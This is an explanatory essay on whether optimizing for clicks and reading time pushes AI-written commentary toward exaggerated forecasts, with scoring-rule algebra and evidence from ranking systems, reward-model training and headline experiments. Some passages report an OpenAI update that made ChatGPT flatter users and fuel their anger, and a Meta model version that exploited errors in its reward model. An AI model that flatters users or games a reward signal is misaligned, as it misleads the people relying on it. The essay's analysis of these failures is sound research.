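# Does Engagement Optimization Push AI-Generated Commentary Toward Alarming Predictions?

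## What counts as an alarming prediction, and where engagement enters

AI commentary is text, audio or video, written largely by a language model, that interprets events or predicts what will happen next, such as a morning news summary or a note on where the stock market is heading. A language model is a program that takes some text, gives a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one, and repeats. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing and then train it further for particular uses. Engagement is what an audience measurably does with an item, such as clicking, sharing, commenting or watching to the end. Engagement optimization means selecting, ranking, rewording or training on content so that engagement rises. If frightening forecasts draw more engagement than dull ones, a system optimized for engagement may produce forecasts more frightening than the evidence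 warrants. The same reasoning applies to forecasts that excite greed or sound very sure.

### A one-in-ten crash, worded four ways

Suppose a market commentary tool has evidence that supports a 10% chance of a stock market crash this year, where "crash" means a fall of at least 30% from January's opening level before the year ends. The tool is hypothetical, but it is now plausible that a program could make a sound estimate. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI forecasting programs with professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so a tool's accuracy depends a good deal on which program it uses.

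Here are four sentences the tool could publish on the strength of its 10%:

- "There is about a one in ten chance of a crash this year."
- "A crash this year is a serious risk."
- "Nobody can be sure, but a crash this year looks like a 40% chance."
- "The crash is coming."

Only "about one in ten" matches the evidence. "A serious risk" gives no number, so one reader may take it to mean 10% and another 50%, and no outcome could prove it wrong. The 40% sentence sounds modest but overstates the risk fourfold. "The crash is coming" presents the crash as certain and omits the deadline.

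Exaggeration is the gap between the probability (or size) a forecast conveys and what the evidence supports. Expressed confidence is how certain the text sounds. People tend to confuse the two, but "it is beyond dispute that the risk is one in ten" sounds certain without exaggerating if the evidence supports that figure. An optimizer, meaning any process that adjusts content to raise a measured number, could increase either one without changing the other.

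Engagement optimization could also change the direction of the forecast. A 10% chance of a crash is a 90% chance of no crash, and if the tool's readers click more on gains than on losses, optimization may favor an optimistic exaggeration such as "this rally has years to run", which leaves them thinking the risk is close to nil.

A change in coverage is the hardest to see. Suppose the tool has sound estimates for twenty possible events this year but publishes only the three frightening ones because those get read. Readers would get a darker picture of the year than the evidence supports, but an auditor who checked the three published numbers would find nothing wrong with them. To catch the problem, the auditor would also need the seventeen unpublished forecasts.

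### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events and about 20 of them happen, those forecasts are well calibrated. Nobody can check calibration on one forecast, because a crash this year would not show that a 10% forecast of a crash was wrong. Calibration is also a fairly lenient test, since a tool that published the historical crash rate every January would pass it without providing any information about the year ahead.

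The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 in a crash year and 0.01 in a quiet one. If crashes happen in one out of ten years like this one, the average is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 in a crash year and 0.16 in a quiet one, averaging 0.18. "The crash is coming", read as 100% for this year, averages 0.90.

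In general, if the true frequency is *p* and the stated probability is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and developers can use one as a training reward.

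In a year when the crash does come, the exaggerator scores better than the honest forecaster, 0.36 against 0.81, so one famous correct call is very poor evidence of skill. The Brier score also penalizes exaggerating the risk of a rare event much more visibly than understating it. A tool that put the crash risk at zero every year would average 0.10, only 0.01 worse than the honest 10% forecast, although a reader who believed it might lose a great deal.

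### Ranking, choosing and training

Engagement can enter when a platform ranks finished items, when a publisher chooses among drafts or headlines, or when a developer trains the model.

The social network X has published much of its code, so its ranking system is unusually easy to examine. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the system from the 2023 release. For each candidate post, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and ranks posts by the total. A reply carried a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. X kept the weighted sum in the version it published in January 2026, but the weights it released that August lowered the weight of a reply to 5.0.

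In a made-up version of the crash example, scored with the 2023 weights, the "one in ten" post has a 2% chance of a like, 0.5% of a repost and 0.5% of a reply, for a score of 0.0825. "The crash is coming" has chances of 8%, 5% and 0.2%, for a score of 0.117. The second post ranks higher with less than half the expected replies because its extra likes and reposts make up for them. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. In their sample of posts from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% for high-credibility sites, among posts with the same total engagement. When they simulated changes to the system, new weights did little to narrow the exposure gap between the two kinds of post, or widened it. Holding back posts with too few predicted replies and quotes narrowed it. Site credibility is a different matter from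 exaggeration in a forecast, but the result is a reason not to treat "engagement" as one quantity, since likes and replies favour different material.

Ranking doesn't change what any story says, but people who read only the top of the feed may see a higher proportion of crash stories than people who read everything. The stories they see may also be gloomier, give larger numbers and sound more confident on average.

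Choosing among drafts comes a step earlier. A language model picks each fragment of text partly at random, so it can write many different versions of the same item, and a publisher can test them on readers and keep the one that gets the most clicks. Suppose the model overstates the crash risk in one draft out of twenty. A publisher who takes the first draft prints an overstatement 5% of the time. If the publisher asks for sixteen drafts instead, the chance that at least one overstates the risk is 56%, and if overstatements always get the most clicks, the publisher will print one 56% of the time, even though the model is the same.

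Advertising already uses something close to this. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has a tool that writes variations of an advertiser's text. The advertiser selects up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system shows the ones that perform best.

Training has the deepest effect because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to make high-reward behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT this way. The company rates the model's responses to a prompt using several reward signals, then updates the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely.

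Most writing has no obvious number to use as a reward, so developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model with reinforcement learning, sampling its answers and scoring them with the reward model. Lambert describes this training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and expressed confidence is partly a matter of style.

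A reward model is a second model that reads an answer and returns a score. Developers usually fit it to pairs of answers, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of one point means A wins about 73% of the time. So if people picked "the crash is coming" over "about one in ten" in 73 comparisons out of 100, the fitted scores would sit about a point apart, and reinforcement learning would then shift the language model towards the first sentence. At no stage does this procedure check whether a crash came. (Whether raters really do favour certainty is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

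Preferences can be inferred from clicks instead of collected by asking people. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model behind Meta's advertising tool this way. They took past ads that differed only in their text, labelled the version with the higher click-through rate (clicks per view) as the preferred one, and fitted a reward model to the pairs. During reinforcement learning, they penalized the model for drifting far from the original model and for length. In a ten-week trial in 2024, they randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate good ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, roughly 3.3% against 3.1%. This is direct evidence that training on clicks can produce text that gets more clicks. It is not evidence about accuracy,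 because the trial measured only clicks, views, ads and ad variations, and an ad for a bookshop, for example, contains no forecast to score.

Tuning a model for engagement does not always raise engagement, because the model is often tuned on an estimate of engagement, and training can exploit errors in that estimate. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up helped to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long randomized tests. The exception was version 12. On samples of user traffic, the reward model scored its replies higher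 than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But the amount of engagement among people who used the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization in regions where the reward model was unreliable, and they now treat 65% as a ceiling.

OpenAI's account concerns another signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company added to ChatGPT's rewards in April 2025 as one of several changes in an update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Tests with a small group of users had looked good, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer. That differs from a stranger's click on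 a headline and from a paid annotator's judgment, so evidence about one of these signals does not necessarily apply to the others.

### Alarming does not mean wrong

The recent record of forecasts about AI is a good reason not to treat the number of frightening forecasts as a measure of distortion. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders, whom many people accused of hype, were only slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

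Some forecasts underestimated AI by a wide margin. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies were at $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize stature was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years. An editor who toned down every dramatic AI forecast in 2025 would have made the coverage less accurate.

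Bold forecasts were not always accurate either. *AI 2027*, a detailed and frightening scenario of runaway AI progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found measurable progress moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to around 75%. Todd thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. The forecasts from this period concern one technology over a year and a half, and most of the errors stem from a single trend that moved faster than expected, so they amount to far fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Anybody who had been bold about everything would have looked wise. Even so, the episode rules out using a forecast's tone to judge its error.

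### What would count as a yes

The evidence has to show both that forecasts got further from outcomes and that rewarding engagement caused this. The cleanest test would give two copies of the crash tool the same evidence and reward one of them for clicks. Suppose readers of the click-rewarded copy came away expecting a 40% chance of a crash each year, readers of the other expected 10%, and crashes kept happening in one year out of ten. The average squared errors would be 0.18 and 0.09, and the reward for clicks would explain the difference. In practice, researchers would need hundreds of questions about many markets and companies, because crashes are too rare to give an answer quickly.

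Much of the evidence people cite doesn't meet that standard. A viral post predicting ruin shows that alarm can be popular. A language model that tends to make gloomy predictions may have learned to do so from its training text, without any engagement signal. If training a model on clicks made its forecasts more dramatic but also more accurate, the answer would be no. Coverage needs its own version of the test, which compares the forecasts a tool published with all those it could have published, because a selection of perfectly calibrated forecasts can still mislead. In every version, a yes means that rewarding engagement moved forecasts away from outcomes.

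## Why rewarding attention can distort a forecast: the theory

Training the crash tool on the Brier score alone creates no incentive to misstate the risk. But the developer probably wants readers too, so suppose the reward also includes a bonus for alarming forecasts. A little algebra shows how far this bonus shifts the forecast that earns the highest reward.

### A bonus for alarm

Let *q* be the tool's honest estimate and *p* the probability it publishes. (The scoring formula in the previous section used these letters the other way round.) The developer rewards the negative of the expected Brier score and adds λ*p*, where λ (lambda) sets how much attention is worth relative to accuracy. The expected reward is

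−*q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)² + λ*p*.

As *p* rises, the reward changes at the rate −2(*p* − *q*) + λ. The reward is highest where that rate is zero, at *p* = *q* + λ/2. With *q* = 10% and λ = 0.6, the tool maximizes its reward by publishing 40%. This worsens its Brier score by 0.09, but the extra attention adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the reward.

Any positive λ causes some exaggeration, because small misstatements barely worsen the expected Brier score. Publishing 11% instead of 10% adds 0.0001 to that score and 0.006 to the attention reward. The formula adds 30 points to every estimate below 70%, whatever the evidence, so 1% becomes 31% and 50% becomes 80%. A reader who knew λ could subtract the 30 points, unless the published forecast was 100%, which could stand for any estimate of 70% or more. If readers prefer good news, λ is negative and the published crash risk falls towards zero.

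### A bonus for standing out

Readers may respond to surprise more than to alarm. Let *b* be the consensus, meaning the probability that other commentators are publishing, and let the bonus be μ(*p* − *b*)², with μ (mu) between 0 and 1. Leaving out the term that doesn't depend on *p*, the expected reward is

−(*p* − *q*)² + μ(*p* − *b*)².

Its rate of change is −2(*p* − *q*) + 2μ(*p* − *b*). Setting that to zero and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 − μ) = *q* − μ*b*. Subtracting *b*(1 − μ) from both sides and dividing by 1 − μ gives

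*p* − *b* = (*q* − *b*)/(1 − μ).

With μ = 0.5, every departure from the consensus doubles. If the consensus is a 30% chance of a crash, a tool whose honest estimate is 40% publishes 50%, and one whose honest estimate is 20% publishes 10%. The same bonus makes the first forecast too frightening and the second too reassuring. A tool that agrees with the consensus publishes its honest estimate.

Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so with a consensus of 10%, honest forecasts of 5% and 3% both become 0%. If μ is above 1, the bonus grows faster than the accuracy penalty, and the highest-scoring forecast is always 0% or 100%.

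If honest estimates scatter evenly around the consensus and none hits a limit, the exaggerations cancel out on average. An auditor who looked only for a lean towards fear would therefore miss this kind of distortion.

### Selection without intent

This distortion can happen even if nobody writes an attention bonus into a reward. In the earlier example of a publisher choosing among sixteen drafts, overstatements always got the most clicks, but a much weaker link is enough to cause it. Suppose the correlation between exaggeration and clicks is 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Exaggeration would then account for only 1% of the variation in clicks, and an editor reading the drafts would probably never notice the link.

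If clicks follow a bell curve, the most-clicked of ten drafts is on average 1.54 standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) above the mean for clicks. With a correlation of 0.1 between clicks and exaggeration, that draft is on average a tenth as far above the mean for exaggeration, or about 0.15 standard deviations. If the crash probabilities in the drafts average 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the average among the most-clicked drafts is about 10.6%.

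That error is trivial if it happens once, but it accumulates if the developer retrains the model to imitate the winning drafts. The next batch of drafts then averages 10.6%, and its winners average 11.2%. After ten rounds the average is about 16%, provided the spread of the drafts and the readers' preferences stay the same.

The drift may not continue. Readers could lose interest as the forecasts get sillier, which would bring the correlation between exaggeration and engagement down to zero. Or the drafts could become so alike that there is little left to select. The developer can also hold the model near its starting point, as Jiang and colleagues did with Meta's advertising model. If half of each round's training examples are winners and half come from the original model, the drift settles at 0.15 standard deviations. If nine-tenths are winners, it settles at 1.35. Limiting the drift this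 way doesn't separate exaggeration from good writing. To do that, somebody has to check the drafts against the evidence before readers choose among them.

### Being right when nobody else is

Economists have studied similar incentives in human forecasters. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled forecasters whose employers pay them for accuracy and for publicity. Those who turn out to be right share the publicity. All the forecasters have the same information and agree on the odds, so they publish the same forecast if only accuracy counts, but if only publicity counts, the share of them predicting each outcome matches its probability.

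If 100 commentators all believe the chance of a crash is 10%, and each must say "crash" or "no crash", then in the publicity-only case ten predict a crash and ninety don't. Each of the ten has a 10% chance of getting a tenth of the publicity, and each of the ninety has a 90% chance of getting a ninetieth. Either way, a commentator can expect 1% of the publicity, so nobody gains by switching. Readers would see the commentators disagree even though they all give a crash the same odds.

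Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth published between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who had the most to gain from publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Forecasters at industrial corporations, which used the numbers mainly for their own planning, differed by an average of 0.37 points. Neither group leaned noticeably towards high or low growth. These results fit the theory but are indirect evidence, since the independents may have had worse models or sincerely held unusual opinions.

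*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who each have some private information. Suppose the public expects growth of 2%, a forecaster's own data point to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 3%. In a contest where only the closest forecast wins, the forecaster does better by moving further from 2%, where the rivals cluster. A small move hardly reduces the chance of being right, but it means sharing the prize with fewer people. When every forecaster reasons this way, the model's formula puts a weight of 0.62 on the private data instead of 0.5, which raises the forecast to about 3.24%. The bonus for standing out would produce the same forecast with μ at about 0.19.

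A proper scoring rule does not solve the problem if only the best score wins. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95%, she wins if it happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy, and they propose lotteries in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning.

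People do play such contests strategically. The winner of a 2017 competition to forecast college basketball games said afterwards that their method included a model of what rivals were likely to submit. AI commentary could get a similar result without any strategy, because a publisher who tries many models for a few months and keeps the top scorer may well keep an overconfident one that got lucky.

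In all these contests a forecaster has to be right to get attention, which limits the exaggeration. Clicks, however, arrive the same morning, long before anyone knows whether there will be a crash. Laster and colleagues also discuss attention that doesn't depend on accuracy. Under the "Rolodex hypothesis", journalists call forecasters with extreme views whether or not those views prove correct, so a permanent pessimist could do well without ever being right. The bonus for alarm works the same way, since the tool receives λ*p* whatever happens to the market.

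### Looking back at the wrong cases

Readers who do check old forecasts may check only the memorable ones. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster used all the available information. Another, the "extremist", had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. The extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. But when only the highest outcomes were scored, about 5% of the total, the extremist's error was smaller, 1.61 against 2.12. A newspaper that reviews market forecasts only after a crash scores them in much the same way.

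In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Forecasters who overreact to what they see make more extreme predictions, so they are overrepresented among the people who get one right. Denrell and Fang found this pattern in interest rate and inflation forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts who had a big success by going against the consensus were the worst over the long term. If readers follow whoever predicted the last crash, the next forecast with a large audience may come from an unusually bad forecaster.

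Choosing which events to cover can have a similar effect even when every item is accurate. *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles* (Nimark, 2014) analyses news that is more likely to appear when an event is unusual. One example is a television segment on the stocks with the day's largest price movements. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stocks move sharply, and a program mentions half of those but only 2% of the rest. It mentions 25 stocks that moved sharply and 19 that didn't, so stocks that moved sharply make up 57% of those mentioned but only 5% of the market.

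The readers in Nimark's model know how the program chooses and allow for it, so they aren't misled. Readers who don't know can be misled, as with the tool in the previous section that published three frightening forecasts out of twenty. The theory is more certain than its importance for the economy. In a 2013 draft, Nimark fitted several models to US data, and the one that fit best made the public signal available in every period. He acknowledged that this may cast doubt on his mechanism.

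### What could hold a forecaster back

Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect, moving forecasts toward what the public already expects. In a second model, Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasters want clients to think they have good private information. Suppose a forecaster's data point to 4% growth when the public expects 2%. She thinks 3% is most likely, so she expects the 4% reading to look like a mistake. She would rather appear to have had data pointing to 3%. An honest forecaster with that data would publish 2.5%, so she publishes 2.5%.

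This works only while clients take forecasts at face value. Once they see through it, the forecaster can credibly tell them only something coarse, such as "higher than expected". In this model, concern for reputation leads forecasters to be vague rather than to report exactly what they believe. It can even lead them to exaggerate if they know how skilled they are, because skilled forecasters have more distinctive views and others may want to look like them. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that reporters were more truthful when the theory predicted they would be, but it also found behaviour the theory had not predicted.

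Real forecasters probably care about both reputation and winning. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) modeled both motives in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* and found that forecasters are honest only when the two exactly offset each other. If public and private information both have a precision of 1 in the model's units, the motives offset when reputation gets one-fifth of the weight. Forecasters exaggerate when reputation gets less weight than that, and stay too close to the consensus when it gets more. The evidence they review on financial analysts is mixed. Two studies of analysts' forecasts found exaggeration, while a study of stock recommendations found signs of herding.

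An outlet's reputation also depends on what its readers already believe. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that people who can't judge a news source directly think better of it when it confirms their expectations. Outlets therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, though less so when readers can learn the truth independently. This slant would make alarming forecasts more likely if readers already expected a crash and less likely if they were calm.

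If repeat readers and subscribers leave when a tool's forecasts are bad, the tool has a more direct reason to be accurate. We can represent this by multiplying the accuracy penalty by some number *k* above 1, which reduces exaggeration but never eliminates it. With the alarm bonus, the best forecast becomes *q* + λ/(2*k*), so with *k* = 10 the crash tool publishes 13% instead of 40%. With the bonus for standing out, the same *k* makes departures from the consensus grow by about 5% instead of doubling.

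Readers would struggle to detect that remainder. Suppose they compare the tool with an honest rival that publishes 10%. If the tool publishes 40%, its average Brier score is worse by 0.09, and after about 16 independent forecasts the gap is twice what chance alone would typically produce. If the tool publishes 13%, the same test takes about 1,600 forecasts. With one crash forecast a year, readers would need about 16 years to detect the exaggeration even at 40%.

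Readers can also leave because they dislike the product, without checking whether its forecasts came true. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for a platform's recommendations. Quality and tricks such as clickbait both raise engagement. Tricks take less effort but make an item worse for readers, who ignore anything that would leave them worse off than reading nothing. Creators therefore add just enough quality to keep readers. In one version, an item's value to the reader is its quality minus its tricks plus one, so an item with three units of tricks needs two units of quality to be no worse than reading nothing.

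The threat that readers will leave therefore makes creators provide some quality, but it doesn't get rid of the tricks. Immorlica and colleagues find that in some cases readers are worse off than if the platform had recommended acceptable items at random. In other cases, ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality would, because creators adapt to the ranking. That would give a platform a selfish reason to change. Their evidence from Twitter, a correlation of 0.13 between how angry a tweet's author seemed and how many likes the tweet got, is weak support because likes are a poor measure of quality. The model also assumes that readers can see the tricks before they decide whether to read. With a forecast they usually can't, because they can't tell from the number alone that a 40% should have been 10%.

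Whether to expect exaggeration or restraint depends mainly on whether the people who supply the attention learn how all the forecasts turned out and give the tool more or less attention as a result. Laster and colleagues assume that heavy users of forecasts monitor accuracy closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. Restraint also requires the optimizing system to count what readers do later. If the crash tool is tuned on clicks within a day, the tuning won't account for a subscriber who cancels in December because the crash didn't come. Selling subscriptions isn't enough to ensure restraint, since some people will renew because they enjoy the drama. The theory predicts the least exaggeration in something like a daily forecast sold to a trading firm that scores every one, and the most in a free app that predicts this year's crash and is optimized for same-day clicks.

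## Experiments on what readers click, share and trust

In the theory, a bonus λ for alarming forecasts pushes the crash tool towards exaggeration only if readers reward alarm. Experiments on headlines and advice give some idea of whether they do, although nearly all of them vary the wording of a text without changing any forecast in it.

### Upworthy's headline tests

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that became famous for clickbait, chose its headlines by experiment. Editors usually had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They picked the most promising ones, showed each to a random share of visitors and compared click-through rates.

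Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used an archive of these tests to find out whether negative words attract clicks. Their data covered 22,743 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with about 105,000 headline variants, 5.7 million clicks and more than 370 million impressions (showings of a headline to a visitor). Many tests varied only the picture, so they analyzed 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines. They used a standard dictionary to identify positive and negative words. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful".

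In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 impressions. Negative words raised clicks most in stories about government and the economy, the topics closest to market commentary. Visitors were shown headlines at random, so the headlines caused the differences in clicks. But editors wrote the headlines, and one with a negative word may differ from its rivals in other ways too.

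A single test was too small for an editor to see this effect. The average headline got about 3,800 impressions and 52 clicks, and reliably detecting a 2.3% difference takes about two million impressions per headline. Choosing the winner of each test could still have made the site more negative, because a headline one standard deviation more negative than average got 1.5% more clicks. In three of the four example tests that Robertson and colleagues print, click rates typically differ from the test's average by about 20%. If that is representative, the correlation between negativity and clicks is around 0.08, close to the 0.1 that produced a slow drift in the earlier example of choosing among ten drafts. However, that example assumed a link between clicks and exaggeration, and a negative word doesn't necessarily exaggerate anything.

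### Fear words lost clicks

Robertson and colleagues also sorted words by emotion, using a different dictionary. They had predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would raise clicks and that words of joy would lower them. As predicted, sadness words raised the odds of a click by 0.7% for each standard deviation, and joy words lowered them by 0.9%. Contrary to the prediction, fear words lowered the odds by 0.7%. Anger words had no clear effect, though they may have had a small one.

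The fear result matters more here than the main finding, because an alarming prediction is one that provokes fear of loss. At Upworthy's average click rate, the effect is one lost click per 10,000 impressions, which is weak evidence that fear repels readers. But it weakens the common inference that frightening forecasts get clicks because negative words do. A tool tuned on these readers' clicks would have been pushed slightly more toward stories about savers who had lost everything than toward predictions that savers might lose everything.

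Counting words is a crude way to measure fear, and it can't measure exaggeration. The dictionary gives "a 10% chance of a crash" and "a 40% chance of a crash" the same score. Other methods may also give a different answer about strong emotion. In *Negatively Valenced and High-Arousal News Headlines Drive Preferential Evidence Accumulation*, Kee, Gong and colleagues (2025) combined five studies, some with brain imaging, and concluded that negative, emotionally arousing headlines do influence what people select.

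### A fault in the archive

In 2024 the archive's creators disclosed that some of the tests were probably not properly randomized. Matias (2024), one of the creators, explains that an outside researcher had noticed tests in which some headlines got far more impressions than others. The likely cause was a cache, which stores ready-made pages to help a website handle bursts of traffic. It seems to have stored only one page at a time, rather than one for each headline in a test, and served that page to everybody until it expired and the next headline's page replaced it. Different headlines would then have reached different visitors at different times of day, and a headline could have won because of who was visiting.

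Matias, Munger and colleagues, in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, count 7,004 tests at risk, or 22% of the archive, all dated between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests. According to Matias, all the results in the main paper held, with nearly identical findings. The correction is therefore no reason to doubt the 2.3% figure or the fear result.

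Reanalyses of the archive have mostly supported the finding on negative words. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original numbers exactly, then had two language models judge the meaning of the headlines instead of counting words. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive ones no longer got fewer. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, found that negative language about a group the reader doesn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negative language about the reader's own group. If that carries over to forecasts, a commentary tool would gain more clicks by blaming a predicted crash on the other party than by predicting a bigger one.

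Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, used Upworthy data to test many wording effects drawn from earlier research and industry advice. The wording features affected clicks, but not always in the direction the earlier work had claimed. Common beliefs about clickbait, including the idea that fear sells, call for similar caution.

### Other sites, other readers

All of that evidence is more than a decade old and comes from one website, Upworthy. The site marketed itself as a positive outlet, so its readers may have been unusual. Its headlines also got fewer clicks in later years, perhaps because the style was no longer new.

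*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, however, reports a much broader test, covering more than 150,000 headline experiments on 398 news platforms around the world. Negative wording had no average effect on engagement, but its effect varied sharply between platforms. Neither the content nor what readers expected of a particular site seemed to explain this variation. In five further experiments with 8,369 people, the reader's goal explained it. People looking for credible news took negative language as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, even on important topics. For people looking for entertainment, the same language could add to the appeal.

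This result comes from 398 platforms rather than one, so it is the better guide to what a typical publisher should expect. Even with an average effect of zero, engagement optimization could still make some sites gloomier, because each optimizer learns from its own site's readers. Suppose negative wording gains clicks on half of all sites and loses them on the other half. After a year of tuning, the first half would be gloomier and the second half more cheerful, but the average tone might not have changed. In that case, an entertainment app would be more likely to produce alarming forecasts than a service whose subscribers want pension advice.

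Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found that some people are more drawn to negative news than others. A personalized feed that learns each user's tastes could send most of the crash stories to the people most drawn to them.

### Reading on and passing it on

Clicks don't measure how much of an article people read. Berger, Moe and Schweidel (2023) studied this in *Linguistic Drivers of Content Consumption*, using 649,129 reading sessions on 35,448 articles from nine sites. They recorded how far each reader scrolled, scored every paragraph for anxious, angry and sad language, and estimated how likely the reader was to continue to the next paragraph. They controlled for topic, publisher, device and many other factors.

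Readers were about 14% more likely to finish an article when its language was one standard deviation more anxious. Angry language raised the likelihood slightly, and sad language lowered it. Berger, Moe and Schweidel attribute these differences to arousal and uncertainty. Anxious people are unsure what will happen and read on to find out, whereas angry people tend to feel certain already. Sadness is less arousing than anxiety or anger.

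The researchers then ran experiments, because the reading sessions alone can't show that the wording was responsible. One of these is closer to market commentary than anything in the Upworthy archive. Nick Kolenda's *Uncertainty holds attention*, a page for marketers, reproduces the opening paragraph that participants read, in which most markets were down over 25% and the average American had lost tens of thousands of dollars. The three versions described the same losses, but investors were sad in one, anxious in another and angry in the third. People who got the anxious version were the most likely to read the whole article.

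Positive emotions can also hold attention. A further experiment compared excitement, hope and contentment, and according to the Keller Center's *Emotional Language*, the more arousing and uncertain emotions held attention better. A tool tuned on reading time could therefore learn to write excitedly about a rally as easily as anxiously about a crash. If uncertainty keeps people reading, the tool might also learn to sound less sure, because "is a crash coming?" could hold readers longer than "the crash is coming". Readers might still come away thinking the chance of a crash is far above 10%.

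Studies disagree on whether people share negative news more than positive news. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Berger and Milkman examined thousands of *New York Times* articles and found that those evoking awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to reach the paper's most-emailed list, while sad ones were less likely to. Overall, positive articles did better than negative ones. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* later found the opposite for sharing on social media, though the results differed between news sites and between platforms. For political articles, people were more willing to share negative ones about their opponents. This evidence is observational, so something else about negative articles, such as the importance of the events, may account for part of the sharing.

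| Emotion in the wording | Clicking the headline (Robertson and colleagues) | Finishing the article (Berger, Moe and Schweidel) | Emailing the article (Berger and Milkman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear or anxiety | 0.7% lower | About 14% higher | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.7% higher | Lower | Lower |
| Anger | No clear effect | Slightly higher | Higher |

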